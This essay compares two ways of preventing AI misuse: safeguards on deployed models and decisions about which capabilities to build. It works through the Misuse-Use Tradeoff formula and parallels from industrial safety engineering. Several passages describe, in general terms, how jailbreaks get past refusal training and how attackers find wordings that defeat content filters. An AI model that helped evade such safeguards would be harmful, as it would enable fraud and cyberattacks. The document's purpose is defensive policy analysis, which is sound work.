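# Preventing AI misuse: safeguards on deployed systems compared with decisions about what to build

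## The two kinds of decision and where the line between them runs

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Fraudsters use AI to write scam messages, and others use it to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. Criminal groups and state-associated hackers use it in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added protections to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey with more than a hundred expert contributors, describes all of these.

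Not every harm from AI is misuse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, sort cases by where the bad intent lies. If a hacker gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure, the user is the adversary, and that is misuse. If the system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent, the term is misalignment. And if a chatbot earnestly suggests glue for keeping the cheese on a pizza, nobody intended any harm and it is simply a mistake. (The DeepMind definition of misuse also requires that the use go against the developer's wishes. The broader definition drops that condition, since somebody who builds a model for fraud and then commits fraud with it has the developer's full approval.)

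A capability is what a model can do when someone competent tries to get it to, whether or not its developer permits it. A model that declines to write malware may still be able to write it. How hard the competent person should try is unsettled. Shah and colleagues suggest roughly as much effort as a motivated attacker would put in, including extra training, better prompts and more computing time. The amount of effort can greatly change the result. They cite Glazunov and Brand, who raised results on a test of hacking skill by up to twenty times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step.

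Many worrying capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that writes working software can also write malware, and one that summarises virology papers for a vaccine researcher can summarise them for someone who intends harm. So the question is usually where someone should intervene between the first plan for a model and the harm, rather than whether a capability is bad in itself.

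An organisation can try to prevent misuse of an AI capability in broadly two ways. It can build the capability, release it to users and add safeguards, which are technical measures for stopping a model from helping with harmful tasks. Or it can decide beforehand not to build the capability, to build it differently, or to leave it out. Following a single model from start to finish shows that the difference between the two is not quite one of late against early, or of engineering against management.

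### From the first plan to the wider world

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose model into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. For misuse, it helps to add the decision whether to train the model at all as a first stage and society's response as a last one, and to consider separately the period when only the company's own staff use the model.

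First, a company's leadership decides whether to train a model and how much to spend on it. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. At this point every option is still open, including not training the model at all, and outsiders usually learn little about the options the company is considering.

Developers and data workers next collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and clean them. They remove duplicates, reduce harmful content, and can remove material that carries dangerous knowledge. Someone also chooses what the model should be good at. These choices are easier to revise before the next phase, pretraining, in which the model picks up its broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The research team can stop it at any time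 but cannot easily undo what the model has already learned. To do that, the team must start again or try to remove the knowledge afterwards.

Post-training turns the base model into something that people can use. The developer shows the model good answers, or asks people to rate its answers and rewards the ones they prefer, and also teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A company that puts a model through hacking exercises in this phase may be strengthening an ability that pretraining left weak. Developers alternate between post-training and testing, so they still have plenty of room to change course, though doing so takes a moderate amount of computing and a lot of labour.

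The company can then use the model internally before releasing it. Decisions about misuse arise at this stage too, as they did with OpenAI's Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out in early August that the unreleased model had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote about strengthening its monitoring and containment across all stages of training, and about the risks of developing and testing such models in-house. A developer in this position can still retrain the model, shelve it, or restrict which employees can access it.

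The release decision comes next and determines who gets the finished model and in what form. Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of access. At the most restricted, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the intermediate degrees, people can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API), or train it further on the company's servers. At the most open, they can download it, with or without the code and data behind it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Its users can run and change it outside the developer's control.

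OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the Astra model above the company's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A model above the Critical threshold can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On the same day, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI would restrict those features because of hacking concerns. So OpenAI had already built the capability and was now deciding who could use it.

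Once a hosted model is in use, its provider can screen prompts and answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse, ban customers and patch weaknesses, often without retraining the model. Other firms may share in these decisions. For example, a shop that builds a customer-service bot on another company's model writes some of the bot's rules. Whoever runs a downloaded model makes all of these choices.

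The last step falls to people who didn't build or deploy the model. Firms that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, employers can train staff to spot fraudulent emails, and governments can stockpile vaccines. These measures can reduce the damage from misuse, though they don't change what the model can do.

A line through the life cycle is useful for sorting measures, but the measures on either side do not work independently, so one might object to drawing it at all. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a version of this objection about safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Many safety cases for AI defend a release by pointing to how the finished system behaves. In aerospace, the paper observes, a plane is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because its test flights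 did not crash. The paper is about alignment rather than misuse, and misuse, unlike bad weather, involves a person looking for the weak point. But the stages depend on each other in misuse too. How much a filter has to catch depends on what training left in the model, and a developer who counts on a good filter may leave more in.

### Two questions that get mixed up

An upstream development decision is an organisation's choice, made before a system is in use, about whether to build a capability and in what form. Deployment-stage safety engineering consists of technical measures, such as filters, monitoring and account checks, that limit harmful use of a capability users already have.

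These definitions differ in both timing and type, since one concerns an early organisational choice and the other a late technical measure. An early decision can also be technical, and a late one organisational, which gives four categories rather than two.

| | Technical measure | Organisational choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Early: the capability does not exist yet** | Engineers filter texts on dangerous pathogens out of the pretraining data | A company's leaders decide not to build a system with a certain harmful capability |
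| **Late: the capability exists** | A provider's software blocks prompts and answers about weapons | A company offers a finished model only to customers it has vetted |

The usual contrast, between a company that declines to build something and a provider that filters answers, covers only two of these four boxes, which makes evidence easy to misread. If attackers keep getting past content filters, that alone does not show that technical fixes do not work, or that late measures do not work. Someone who draws the first conclusion may lose interest in filtering the training data, and someone who draws the second may lose interest in vetting customers.

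Timing is the easier of the two axes to apply. The boundary between technical and organisational measures is less clear, because most measures need both a rule and software. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a taxonomy of protective measures, lists content controls under technical safeguards, and access management, staged release and monitoring after deployment under operational processes. Bengio and colleagues count the monitoring of user interactions as a technical safeguard. Neither is wrong, because software flags the suspicious account and a policy (perhaps a person) determines what happens to it.

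### Three tests for placing a measure

Even timing is misleading if it means only the date the work was done. Three questions separate the two kinds of decision better: whether the capability still exists in the model afterwards, who can undo the measure and what that would take, and whether the measure must work anew on every request.

In clear cases, the answers all indicate the same kind of decision. If a company never trains a hacking model, the capability doesn't exist, only someone able to train such a model can reverse the outcome, and nothing has to happen when a user types a question. A content filter leaves the capability intact. The provider can switch the filter off, an attacker can look for wording that gets past it, and every new prompt is another chance for it to fail.

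The answer to the first question is a matter of degree. Shah and colleagues propose that a developer has fully removed a capability if restoring it would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to bring a capability back. A measure that falls well short of full removal can still be worth having, especially for a model whose weights the company does not release.

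The tests place filtering the pretraining data with upstream decisions, as a way for engineers to carry one out, even though it involves classifiers and error rates like the filters on a running service. If the filter catches enough, the model never acquires the knowledge. To undo that, somebody has to train the model on the missing material, which requires the material itself and either the weights or a provider that lets customers do further training. The data filter also does nothing after pretraining, whatever users ask. However, the finished system may have access to the web, and a model that never learned something may still be able to look it up. The tests then have to be applied separately to the model and to the system around it.

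Refusal training belongs with the safeguards on deployed systems, even though the developer does it before release and it changes the model's weights. In the basic version, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of harmless replies to harmful requests, or on pairs of replies with the better one labeled. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that the effect is fairly shallow. One study describes this sort of training as a thin wrapper around abilities the base model already has, and another finds that most of the effect comes from changing the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply. Because the capability remains, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and a user without them can try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the training. The model also has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones each time a request arrives. Bengio, Clare and colleagues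 (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*'s second update of that year, drew much the same distinction between preventing a harmful capability from arising and training a model that may have it to resist misuse.

The decision whether to release a model's weights fits neither definition and needs its own name. It is an organisational decision that comes after the model is built, yet publishing the weights is harder to reverse than almost any earlier decision. Whatever its other merits, publishing protects nobody from misuse and mostly gives up protections. Once the weights are on other people's computers, requests no longer pass through the developer, so the developer cannot check them. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual abusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else saved.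 A company that withholds the weights can still publish them later.

Identity checks on users involve both kinds of decision. Choosing to let only, say, established security firms use a model's hacking features is a release decision. Verifying that the person logging in works for such a firm requires software, which is deployment-stage safety engineering. The capability remains available to everyone who passes the check. The provider can relax the rule at any time, and an impostor can defeat the check with a stolen or borrowed account. The check can run only when somebody opens an account or logs in, so it has fewer occasions to fail than a filter has, but a single failure lets through every later request from that account.

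When the tests disagree, the first should count most, because it determines what there is to protect. Under that test, a decision can be upstream even after launch. For example, if a company has sold a model for a year and then declines to train the next version on exploit-writing, it has made an upstream decision about that capability.

### Where other classifications draw the line

Two well-known schemes classify measures against AI misuse differently. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal chain with five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. (Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain, a related sequence, starts from the attacker's capabilities.) In the paper's running example, a company develops a general-purpose model and makes it available, a criminal uses it to write personalised phishing emails, the emails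 get him into an arms manufacturer's files, and the sale of the files to a foreign state leads to further deaths. A separate set of interventions comes before each link. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues sorts technical safeguards into three groups: techniques for developing safer models, monitoring and control during deployment, and tools for tracking AI models and their output in the wider world.

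| Measure | By the three tests | Bernardi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not building a harmful capability | Upstream decision | Development | Outside the technical safeguards |
| Filtering pretraining data | Upstream decision | Development, by its definition | Developing safer models |
| Training a model to refuse | Deployment-stage engineering | Development | Developing safer models |
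| Filtering prompts and answers | Deployment-stage engineering | Diffusion, as a benefit of API access | Monitoring and control |
| Marking output as AI-made | Deployment-stage engineering | Development or diffusion | Tracking in the wider world |
| Offering a model only through an API | Release decision | Diffusion | A separate discussion of open-weight models |

Refusal training can fall on either side of the line, depending on where the line is drawn. Bernardi and colleagues group making a model more likely to refuse with never building it, because both act before the system reaches anybody. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to separate interventions that affect which capabilities exist and who gets them (they call these "capability-modifying") from those that help society cope with capabilities already in circulation. They compare this to the difference between cutting carbon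 emissions and building for a warmer climate. The term "capability-modifying" can mislead, since it includes banning an abusive customer, which changes the customer's access but leaves the model exactly as able as before.

The 2026 report sorts safeguards by where engineers apply them. It groups data curation with refusal training because both shape the model's parameters, although data curation aims to keep knowledge out of the model and refusal training aims to govern how the model uses it. The list covers only technical safeguards, so it leaves out the decision not to train a model. A reader looking there for alternatives to filters would find better training methods but might overlook that option.

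Shah and colleagues classify safeguards by the attacker's route. They call a measure a deployment mitigation if it keeps a bad actor from reaching a dangerous capability through the company's interface, and a security mitigation if it keeps him from stealing the weights. Data filtering therefore counts as a deployment mitigation, along with refusal training, monitoring and vetted access, even though it is finished before there is a model to deploy. They mention the option of not building such a system at all only to set it aside, because although an unbuilt system could do no harm, the world would lose its benefits.

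These differences affect any claim about which kind of measure prevents more misuse. Suppose refusal training blocks a large share of harmful requests to hosted models. That counts as a success for intervening in development under Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, but for deployment mitigations under Shah and colleagues'. Under the three tests, it counts as a success for deployment-stage safety engineering, because the model was capable of answering every one of those requests.

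## What it means for one kind of decision to have more influence

Two people can agree on which measures are upstream decisions and which are safeguards, look at the same evidence, and still disagree about which kind matters more. Often this is because one is asking how much harm a measure prevents in total, while the other is asking where the next million dollars should go.

"More important" can mean at least four things. The simplest is the total harm a measure prevents, which is the difference between the harm without it and the harm with it. Someone with a budget will care more about how much harm the next unit of effort prevents, whether that effort is money, staff time or political pressure. The total can be large and the effect of further effort small when a measure already prevents most of the harm it can. Researchers at Microsoft and Google once estimated that internet users would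 see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in anti-spam technology. Spam filters therefore prevent a lot of harm in total, but adding one more engineer to the spam team may prevent very little.

A measure can also be important because it prevents a lot of harm for each legitimate use it blocks, which a company with paying customers will ask about. Or it can be important because it prevents harm that nothing later could have prevented. If a safeguard stops an attack that the next safeguard would have stopped anyway, it has achieved less than the number of attacks it stopped suggests. In all four senses of importance, a measure has not prevented an attack if the blocked attacker carries it out with another tool.

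Which of two measures has more influence can depend on the question being asked. Suppose a company is planning a model that writes software, and misuse of the model's hacking skills would do 100 units of harm a year (an invented number) if nobody tried to prevent it. The company can leave exploit-writing out of the training, or it can include it and filter the requests.

| | Leaving the skill out | Filtering requests | Ahead |
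|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented in total | 70 units | 60 units | Leaving it out |
| Harm prevented by another $1 million | 1 unit | 5 units | Filtering |
| Harm prevented per 1% of legitimate use lost | 7 units (10% lost) | 30 units (2% lost) | Filtering |
| Harm that nothing later could have prevented | 20 units | 5 units | Leaving it out |

Leaving the skill out does not prevent all the harm, because a model that is good at ordinary programming also picks up some hacking. An extra million dollars does little for a decision the company has already made, but the filter's engineers can use it to find attacks they missed. Security firms also lose more useful work when the skill is missing than when a filter occasionally blocks them. However, some of the harm would come from people who steal a copy of the model and run it without the filter, and in this example banks, employers and police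 could not stop 20 units of that harm. Leaving the skill out therefore prevents more harm, even though filtering is the better investment.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest way to expose people to harm that nothing later can prevent. In other cases, whether later safeguards can prevent the harm depends on when it occurs. Bernardi and colleagues note that society typically adapts to the risks of a new technology over time, pointing to pedestrian road collisions and the number of smokers, both of which rose and later fell. A forgery that no bank can detect this year may be easy to detect in five years. A claim that only an early decision could have prevented some harm should therefore specify the period it covers, and it gets weaker the longer defenders have to catch up.

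### The Misuse Chain and the bluntness of early measures

In *Preventing harms from AI misuse*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue that restricting access to some AI capabilities will probably become increasingly necessary. They start from a three-stage "Misuse Chain", in which a malicious actor gets the capabilities he needs, he uses them to do harm, and other people respond by punishing him or helping the victim.

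A fraudster might clone a customer's voice to talk a bank into a transfer. The company behind the voice tool can demand proof that the voice's owner agreed. The bank can call the customer back before it pays, and if it pays anyway, the police can prosecute and the bank can refund the money. What happens at one stage also affects the others. In the United States, a cardholder can challenge unauthorised charges above $50, so financial institutions have a reason to invest in security before any fraud happens.

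Anderljung and Hazell argue that measures tend to become less targeted as they move up the chain, and that those near the top can rule out whole classes of use. This is largely because decisions higher up are made with less information. Suppose someone asks a model for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. He could be a criminal, or a professional hired by the network's owner to look for weaknesses. A developer deciding a year earlier what to train knows nothing about him. A filter's operator can see his question and perhaps his earlier ones, and the police know that somebody broke into the network. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* makes the similar point that how harmful a model is often depends heavily on context as well as on the model itself. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer measures that limit or respond to the harm, where those are enough.

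Anderljung and Hazell, however, count both a filter and a decision not to build as interventions on capabilities, so this argument does not quite compare the two. They treat a capability as something an attacker obtains, which a filter can prevent even though the model still has the capability. Their examples include blocking an image model's sexual output, watching for users who keep producing inappropriate content, keeping a system closed, not developing it, and controlling the export of chips. They contrast all of these with measures such as the bank's phone call and the police. The point about information still applies to filters and decisions not to build, but only as a tendency, in that a filter's operator generally knows more than a planner does.

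There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a content policy that forbids a language model to write anything about violence is a rule for a deployed system, but it is a blunt measure that also hampers novelists. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues more generally that current approaches force a crude choice between blanket restrictions and permissive policies. It proposes controls that take account of what a user is authorised to see.

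In one example of an early decision, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a model so that its knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language went into separate modules. Deleting a module removed the capability about as effectively as never training on the material, and in its own tests the company found no loss of general performance. Deleting the virology module would still make the model less useful to virologists, but not to people in unrelated fields such as history.

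### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff as a formula

Measures against misuse usually hinder some legitimate use as well. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and in 2023 they also expressed it as the product of two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the harm of all misuse divided by the value of all legitimate use. It equals the number of misuses per legitimate use, multiplied by the ratio of the harm of an average misuse to the value of an average legitimate use. If there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and an average misuse does 50,000 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good, the Value Ratio is 5.

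The Targetedness Ratio is the percentage by which a measure reduces the harm of misuse, divided by the percentage by which it reduces the value of legitimate use. It equals how many times more likely the measure is to catch a misuse than a legitimate use, multiplied by how many times more, in percentage terms, it reduces the harm of the misuses it catches than the value of the legitimate uses it catches. Suppose a filter flags 90% of misuse and 1% of legitimate use. Half of the legitimate users it flags rephrase their request and get what they wanted, but none of the misusers do. The filter is 90 times more likely to flag a misuse, and a flagged misuser is twice as likely to be stopped as a flagged legitimate user, so the Targetedness Ratio is 180.

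The harm the measure prevents outweighs the useful value it destroys only if the product of the two ratios is above 1. The measure is then worth having unless it costs too much to run.

The 2023 text defines the Targetedness Ratio in words as the fall in the value of use divided by the fall in the harm of misuse, which is the inverse of the ratio in its equation. By the worded definition, with a Value Ratio of 5, the very good filter just described would score 5 × (0.5 / 90), or about 0.03, and fail the test. If a measure blocked every legitimate user and no criminals, its score would be infinite. The equation is the version to use, and it fits the rest of the text, which associates a high ratio with little effect on legitimate use.

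### A filter compared with not building

Call the Value Ratio V, and measure everything in units of the total value of legitimate use, so that all the misuse together does V units of harm. The numbers that follow are invented. A filter stops 90% of the misuse and 0.5% of the use, so its net gain is 0.9V − 0.005. Not building the capability stops all of both, for a net gain of V − 1. (This takes for granted that nobody else builds it.)

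At V = 5, the filter gains 4.495 and not building gains 4. Both pass the test, with products of 900 and 5, so either would be better than doing nothing, but the filter is better. The two gains are equal when V − 1 = 0.9V − 0.005, which happens at V = 9.95. Above that point, not building is better, because the tenth of the misuse that gets past the filter does more harm than the remaining 99.5% of legitimate use is worth.

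More generally, if a filter stops a share *m* of the harm and a share *u* of the legitimate use, not building is better once V exceeds (1 − *u*) / (1 − *m*). Filters of different quality give the following thresholds.

| Misuse harm stopped | Legitimate use lost | Not building wins above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | V = 1.99 |
| 90% | 0.5% | V = 9.95 |
| 90% | 5% | V = 9.5 |
| 90% | 20% | V = 8 |
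| 99% | 0.5% | V = 99.5 |
| 99% | 5% | V = 95 |

The crossing point depends mostly on how much harm the filter misses. If the filter blocks forty times as much legitimate use, the point falls only from 9.95 to 8, because not building would lose all of that use anyway. If the filter misses 1% of the harm instead of 10%, the point rises from 9.95 to 99.5.

Here *m* is the share of harm that safeguards prevent, which can be very different from the share of attempts they stop. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, but the other 1% come from the most skilled attackers and would have caused half of the harm. Then *m* is only 50%, and not building has more influence once V reaches about 2.

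A company can use the formula to check whether a single measure is better than nothing, but it can't rank two measures by comparing their products. At V = 20, the filter's product is 3,600 and the product for not building is 20, yet not building gains 19 and the filter gains only 17.995. So a filter can prevent far more harm per legitimate use lost and still be the wrong choice. To choose between the two, a company has to apply the formula to the step from one measure to the other. If it already plans to have the filter, not building would stop the remaining 10% of the misuse and give up the remaining 99.5% of the use. That step is worthwhile only if V × (10 / 99.5) is above 1, which requires V to be above 9.95, the same threshold as before.

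V also depends on how much of the model the company proposes not to build. Suppose a model's legitimate uses are worth 100 units, including 1 unit from uses that need hacking skills, and misuse of those skills does 20 units of harm. For the whole model, V is 0.2, and not building it would lose a net 80 units. For the hacking skills alone, V is 20, and leaving them out would gain 19 units, about one more than the filter would. This assumes engineers can remove the hacking skills without damaging the rest of the model, so results like Anthropic's matter to the comparison.

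All of this requires an estimate of V, which is hard to make. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describe three stages for judging how likely a particular misuse is. They ask whether the system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone in the real world uses it for that purpose. They leave the severity of the harm to other research, so even a thorough study of this kind helps estimate the number of misuses but not how bad the average one is.

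Evaluators can also easily overestimate harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends asking what risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has. An evaluator has to name the actor, the bottleneck the model removes, the resulting change in speed, scale or required expertise, and the physical constraints that remain. If V looks like 12 but half of the harm would happen anyway with a search engine and older software, V should be 6, and the better choice changes from not building to using the filter. CSIS also asks whether the same capability helps defenders, which would make legitimate use worth more and lower V again.

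When V is very uncertain, its average matters more than its most likely value, because both net gains rise linearly with V. Suppose a company sees a 90% chance that V is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 100. The average is 10.9, and not building has a slightly higher expected net gain than the filter (9.9 against 9.805), even though the filter would be the better choice in nine cases out of ten. Two people who agree completely about how good the filter is may still disagree about building the capability, because they disagree about the unlikely case in which V is very large.

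### Why shares of credit do not add up

A developer who uses several measures may want to know what share of the protection came from each. There is no single answer when an attack has to get past one stage after another. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a model faces 100 attempted attacks a year. Filtering the pretraining data alone would defeat 90% of them, leaving 10 that succeed, and filtering the requests alone would defeat 80%, leaving 20. With both, 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 succeed, so the two measures together prevent 98.

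If each measure gets credit for what it would prevent alone, data filtering gets 90 attacks and request filtering gets 80, a total of 170 when there were only 100 attacks. If each gets credit only for what it adds to the other, data filtering gets 18 and request filtering gets 8, which leaves 72 prevented attacks credited to neither. Averaging the two methods gives 54 and 44, which sum to the 98 attacks prevented, but this is an accounting convention. A company that switched off its request filter would suffer 8 more successful attacks, not 44.

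The value of further work at one stage also depends on the other stage. If engineers halve the number of attacks that the request filter misses, they prevent 10 more attacks when the filter is the only protection, but only 1 more when data filtering is already in place. So a safeguard's measured benefit may be small only because another safeguard already prevents many of the same attacks.

Reductions by a factor are easier to combine: a tenfold reduction followed by a fivefold one makes a fiftyfold one, which would cut 100 successful attacks to 2. But this assumes that the stages fail independently. The attackers skilled enough to make up for the knowledge missing from the model may also be the ones who can fool the request filter. In that case, the filter stops none of the 10 attacks left after the first reduction.

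### Three conditions for restricting a capability

Since good estimates of V are rare, Anderljung and Hazell also give three conditions in plain language. The case for restricting a capability is strongest when the potential harm is especially large, when measures at the other stages would not be enough by themselves, and when it is possible to restrict the capability in a targeted way. Their 2023 post requires only that "some or all" of these hold. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a journal version of the argument, is slightly more cautious. It defends restrictions only "in some circumstances" when harm is high, other measures are insufficient and targeted restrictions exist.

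The conditions correspond fairly closely to the formula. Large potential harm means a high V, and a targeted restriction has a high Targetedness Ratio. V also depends on whether later measures suffice, because a restriction gets credit only for preventing harm that those measures would have let through. Later measures work badly against nuclear weapons. The weapons are difficult to defend against, and states would rather not rely on the threat of retaliation, so they try to limit who gets them.

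Under the condition about targeting, a good filter strengthens the case for restricting a capability in some way but weakens the case for not building it, because the filter is itself a targeted means. Where a capability has substantial legitimate uses, the case for not building it has to rest on the other two conditions. The harm must be so large, and the filter and everything after it must let so much through, that the remaining harm outweighs all the good uses.

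Anderljung and Hazell think developers should not build or release systems designed to cause harm at all. If a model's only purpose is to strip watermarks from AI-made images so that nobody can trace them, not building it prevents hardly any legitimate use.

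## The general arguments for acting early and for acting late

People who argue about AI misuse often rely on a general rule instead of estimating V. Some say that prevention works best early, and others say that nobody can prevent a harm before seeing what it looks like. Both rules predate AI and come from experience with machines, chemicals and weapons.

The case for acting early has three premises:

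1. Removing a hazard is more reliable than containing it.
2. A dangerous capability is a hazard.
3. Developers can remove it at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises hold, developers should leave a dangerous capability out of a model rather than build it in and add safeguards. Safety engineers have defended the first premise for decades, but the second and third are less certain for AI.

### Why engineers prefer to remove a hazard

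NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US research institute for workplace safety, ranks five ways of protecting workers by their general effectiveness. NIOSH wrote it for workplaces, so the AI examples here are only analogies.

| Control | In a workplace | For a model's hacking skills |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Do not train the skills |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Offer a model that explains security flaws but cannot exploit them |
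| Engineering controls | Install barriers or ventilation | Filter prompts and answers |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and limit access to machinery | Write usage rules and vet customers |
| Protective equipment | Give workers respirators | Potential victims defend their own networks |

The first three rank higher because they need little action from the people at risk, whereas a respirator protects only someone who wears it correctly every day. NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution can be the hardest to introduce into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. It also warns that a substitute can bring new risks.

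Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, made a similar case in a 1978 article called *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. Four years earlier, cyclohexane had leaked and exploded at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killing 28 people. Kletz asked whether a plant needed to hold so much of the material at all, where others might have added better valves and alarms. His "inherently safer design" means using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it with a safer one, handling it under milder conditions, or simplifying the plant so that less can go wrong.

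The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, illustrates why Kletz distrusted containment. A pesticide plant released methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a gas scrubber and a flare tower that could have reduced the release, but none of them was working properly. Kletz pointed out that methyl isocyanate was only an intermediate, so the plant could have used it immediately instead of storing tonnes of it.

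*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the same order in machinery standards. Under ISO 12100, a manufacturer first tries to remove the hazard through the design, for example by choosing a less powerful engine so that no moving part can hit anyone hard. The manufacturer then adds protection, such as a light barrier that stops the machine, and finally warns users about the remaining risk.

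Discovering a hazard late can be expensive, as early American missiles show. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, recounts that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of entering service. In one case, engineers had designed the silo elevator's counterweights to raise a fuelled missile for firing, but had not considered that someone would have to lower it, still fuelled, after a drill. The missile fell the last five feet and destroyed the silo. The Air Force retired the whole weapon system because correcting the safety problems that investigators found would have cost too much.

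Industry does not always follow the principle. Leveson writes that Kletz argued strongly for a whole-system approach to safety, but that chemical companies still relied mainly on reliable components and protective devices. They often analysed hazards late in the design or on existing plants, when adding a device was the only alternative to costly changes.

### How much is decided early

Advocates of early action sometimes cite an estimate of how many safety decisions are made early in design. Leveson, in *An Introduction to System Safety*, an article for a NASA magazine, writes that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the early phases of concept development, requirements definition, and architectural design. She gives no source there, but her 2003 white paper attributes the same range to William Johnson's 1980 book *MORT Safety Assurance Systems*. Leveson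 (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, instead writes that Frola and Miller "claim" that 70–80 percent of the most critical safety decisions are made during early concept development.

The three versions differ in the range, the kind of decision and the phases they cover. None of the passages explains how the decisions were counted or what counts as a single decision. The figure is best read as the judgement of experienced engineers, and it should not be cited as a measurement in an argument about AI. Even a correct count would give a share of decisions, not of accidents, and one late decision may matter more than nine early ones.

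For *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, the British Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and gave each a primary cause. It attributed 15 to poor specification (wrong or missing requirements), 5 to design and implementation, 2 to installation, 5 to operation and maintenance, and 7 to changes made after the system was running. So in 20 of the 34 incidents, or 59%, the primary cause arose before the equipment was installed.

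The sample is small, and hindsight makes this kind of result more likely, since investigators can nearly always imagine a specification that would have prevented the accident. A more serious problem for the argument about AI is that many control systems exist to contain a hazard, so an early mistake in specifying one is a mistake in planning a safeguard. A company that carefully designs its request filter while the model is still training is also acting early in this sense. The British count supports careful planning, but it does not compare removing a hazard with containing it.

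*System safety management lessons learned from the US Army acquisition process* describes an audit that also worked backwards, tracing the hazards remaining in recently fielded equipment through the Army's acquisition process. The audit aimed to find practices worth changing rather than to divide responsibility between early and late decisions.

There are better numbers on the cost of correcting mistakes. Researchers examined seven years of records from two drone programmes at an aerospace company and found that the designs missed 58 of 211 system-level requirements. They traced 32 of the misses to decisions made before the company settled on a concept, 25 to the design work that followed, and 1 to work after the design freeze. An early mistake that surfaced only in system testing or in service took about 13 times as much work to correct. The researchers calculated that 86% of the cost of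 the work, including expected rework, was determined before the design freeze.

The study measured rework, not safety. A missed requirement might be a drone that weighed too much or an electronics module that overheated. The engineers discovered 43 of the 58 problems only during testing or in service, 13 of them no sooner than the final flight tests. Early decisions were the most expensive to get wrong, but the engineers also got them wrong most often, so trying to settle everything early has its own risks.

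The safety benefit is harder to measure because it consists of accidents that did not happen. The US *Air Force System Safety Handbook* puts the cost of the contractor's safety work on the F-14 fighter at about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft. It argues that saving a single plane would repay the programme many times over. But the handbook calls a specific assessment of the payoff "difficult at best".

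Leveson's explanation of why late safety work fails is more persuasive than any of the percentages. Safety analysts often deliver their results when major changes are no longer practical. The designers then have little choice but to defend the existing design, and if they lose the argument, they patch it. A company that tests a model for dangerous skills only after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it may be in the same position.

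### What changes when someone wants the accident

Industrial accidents, such as the cyclohexane leak at Flixborough, involve no adversary trying to defeat the safeguards. This matters for the first premise because engineers' confidence in containment often depends on barriers failing independently. Leveson explains that a nuclear plant's safety case treats a disturbance, a failed protection system and failed physical barriers as independent events because different physical principles govern them. A model's filters are no longer independent once an attacker finds a wording that gets past all of them.

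An adversary strengthens the case for removing a hazard over containing it, but also makes it less certain that removal will prevent the harm. Workers do not look for a toxic solvent elsewhere when their factory stops using it, but an attacker who finds one model useless can try another, and may be able to retrain the first.

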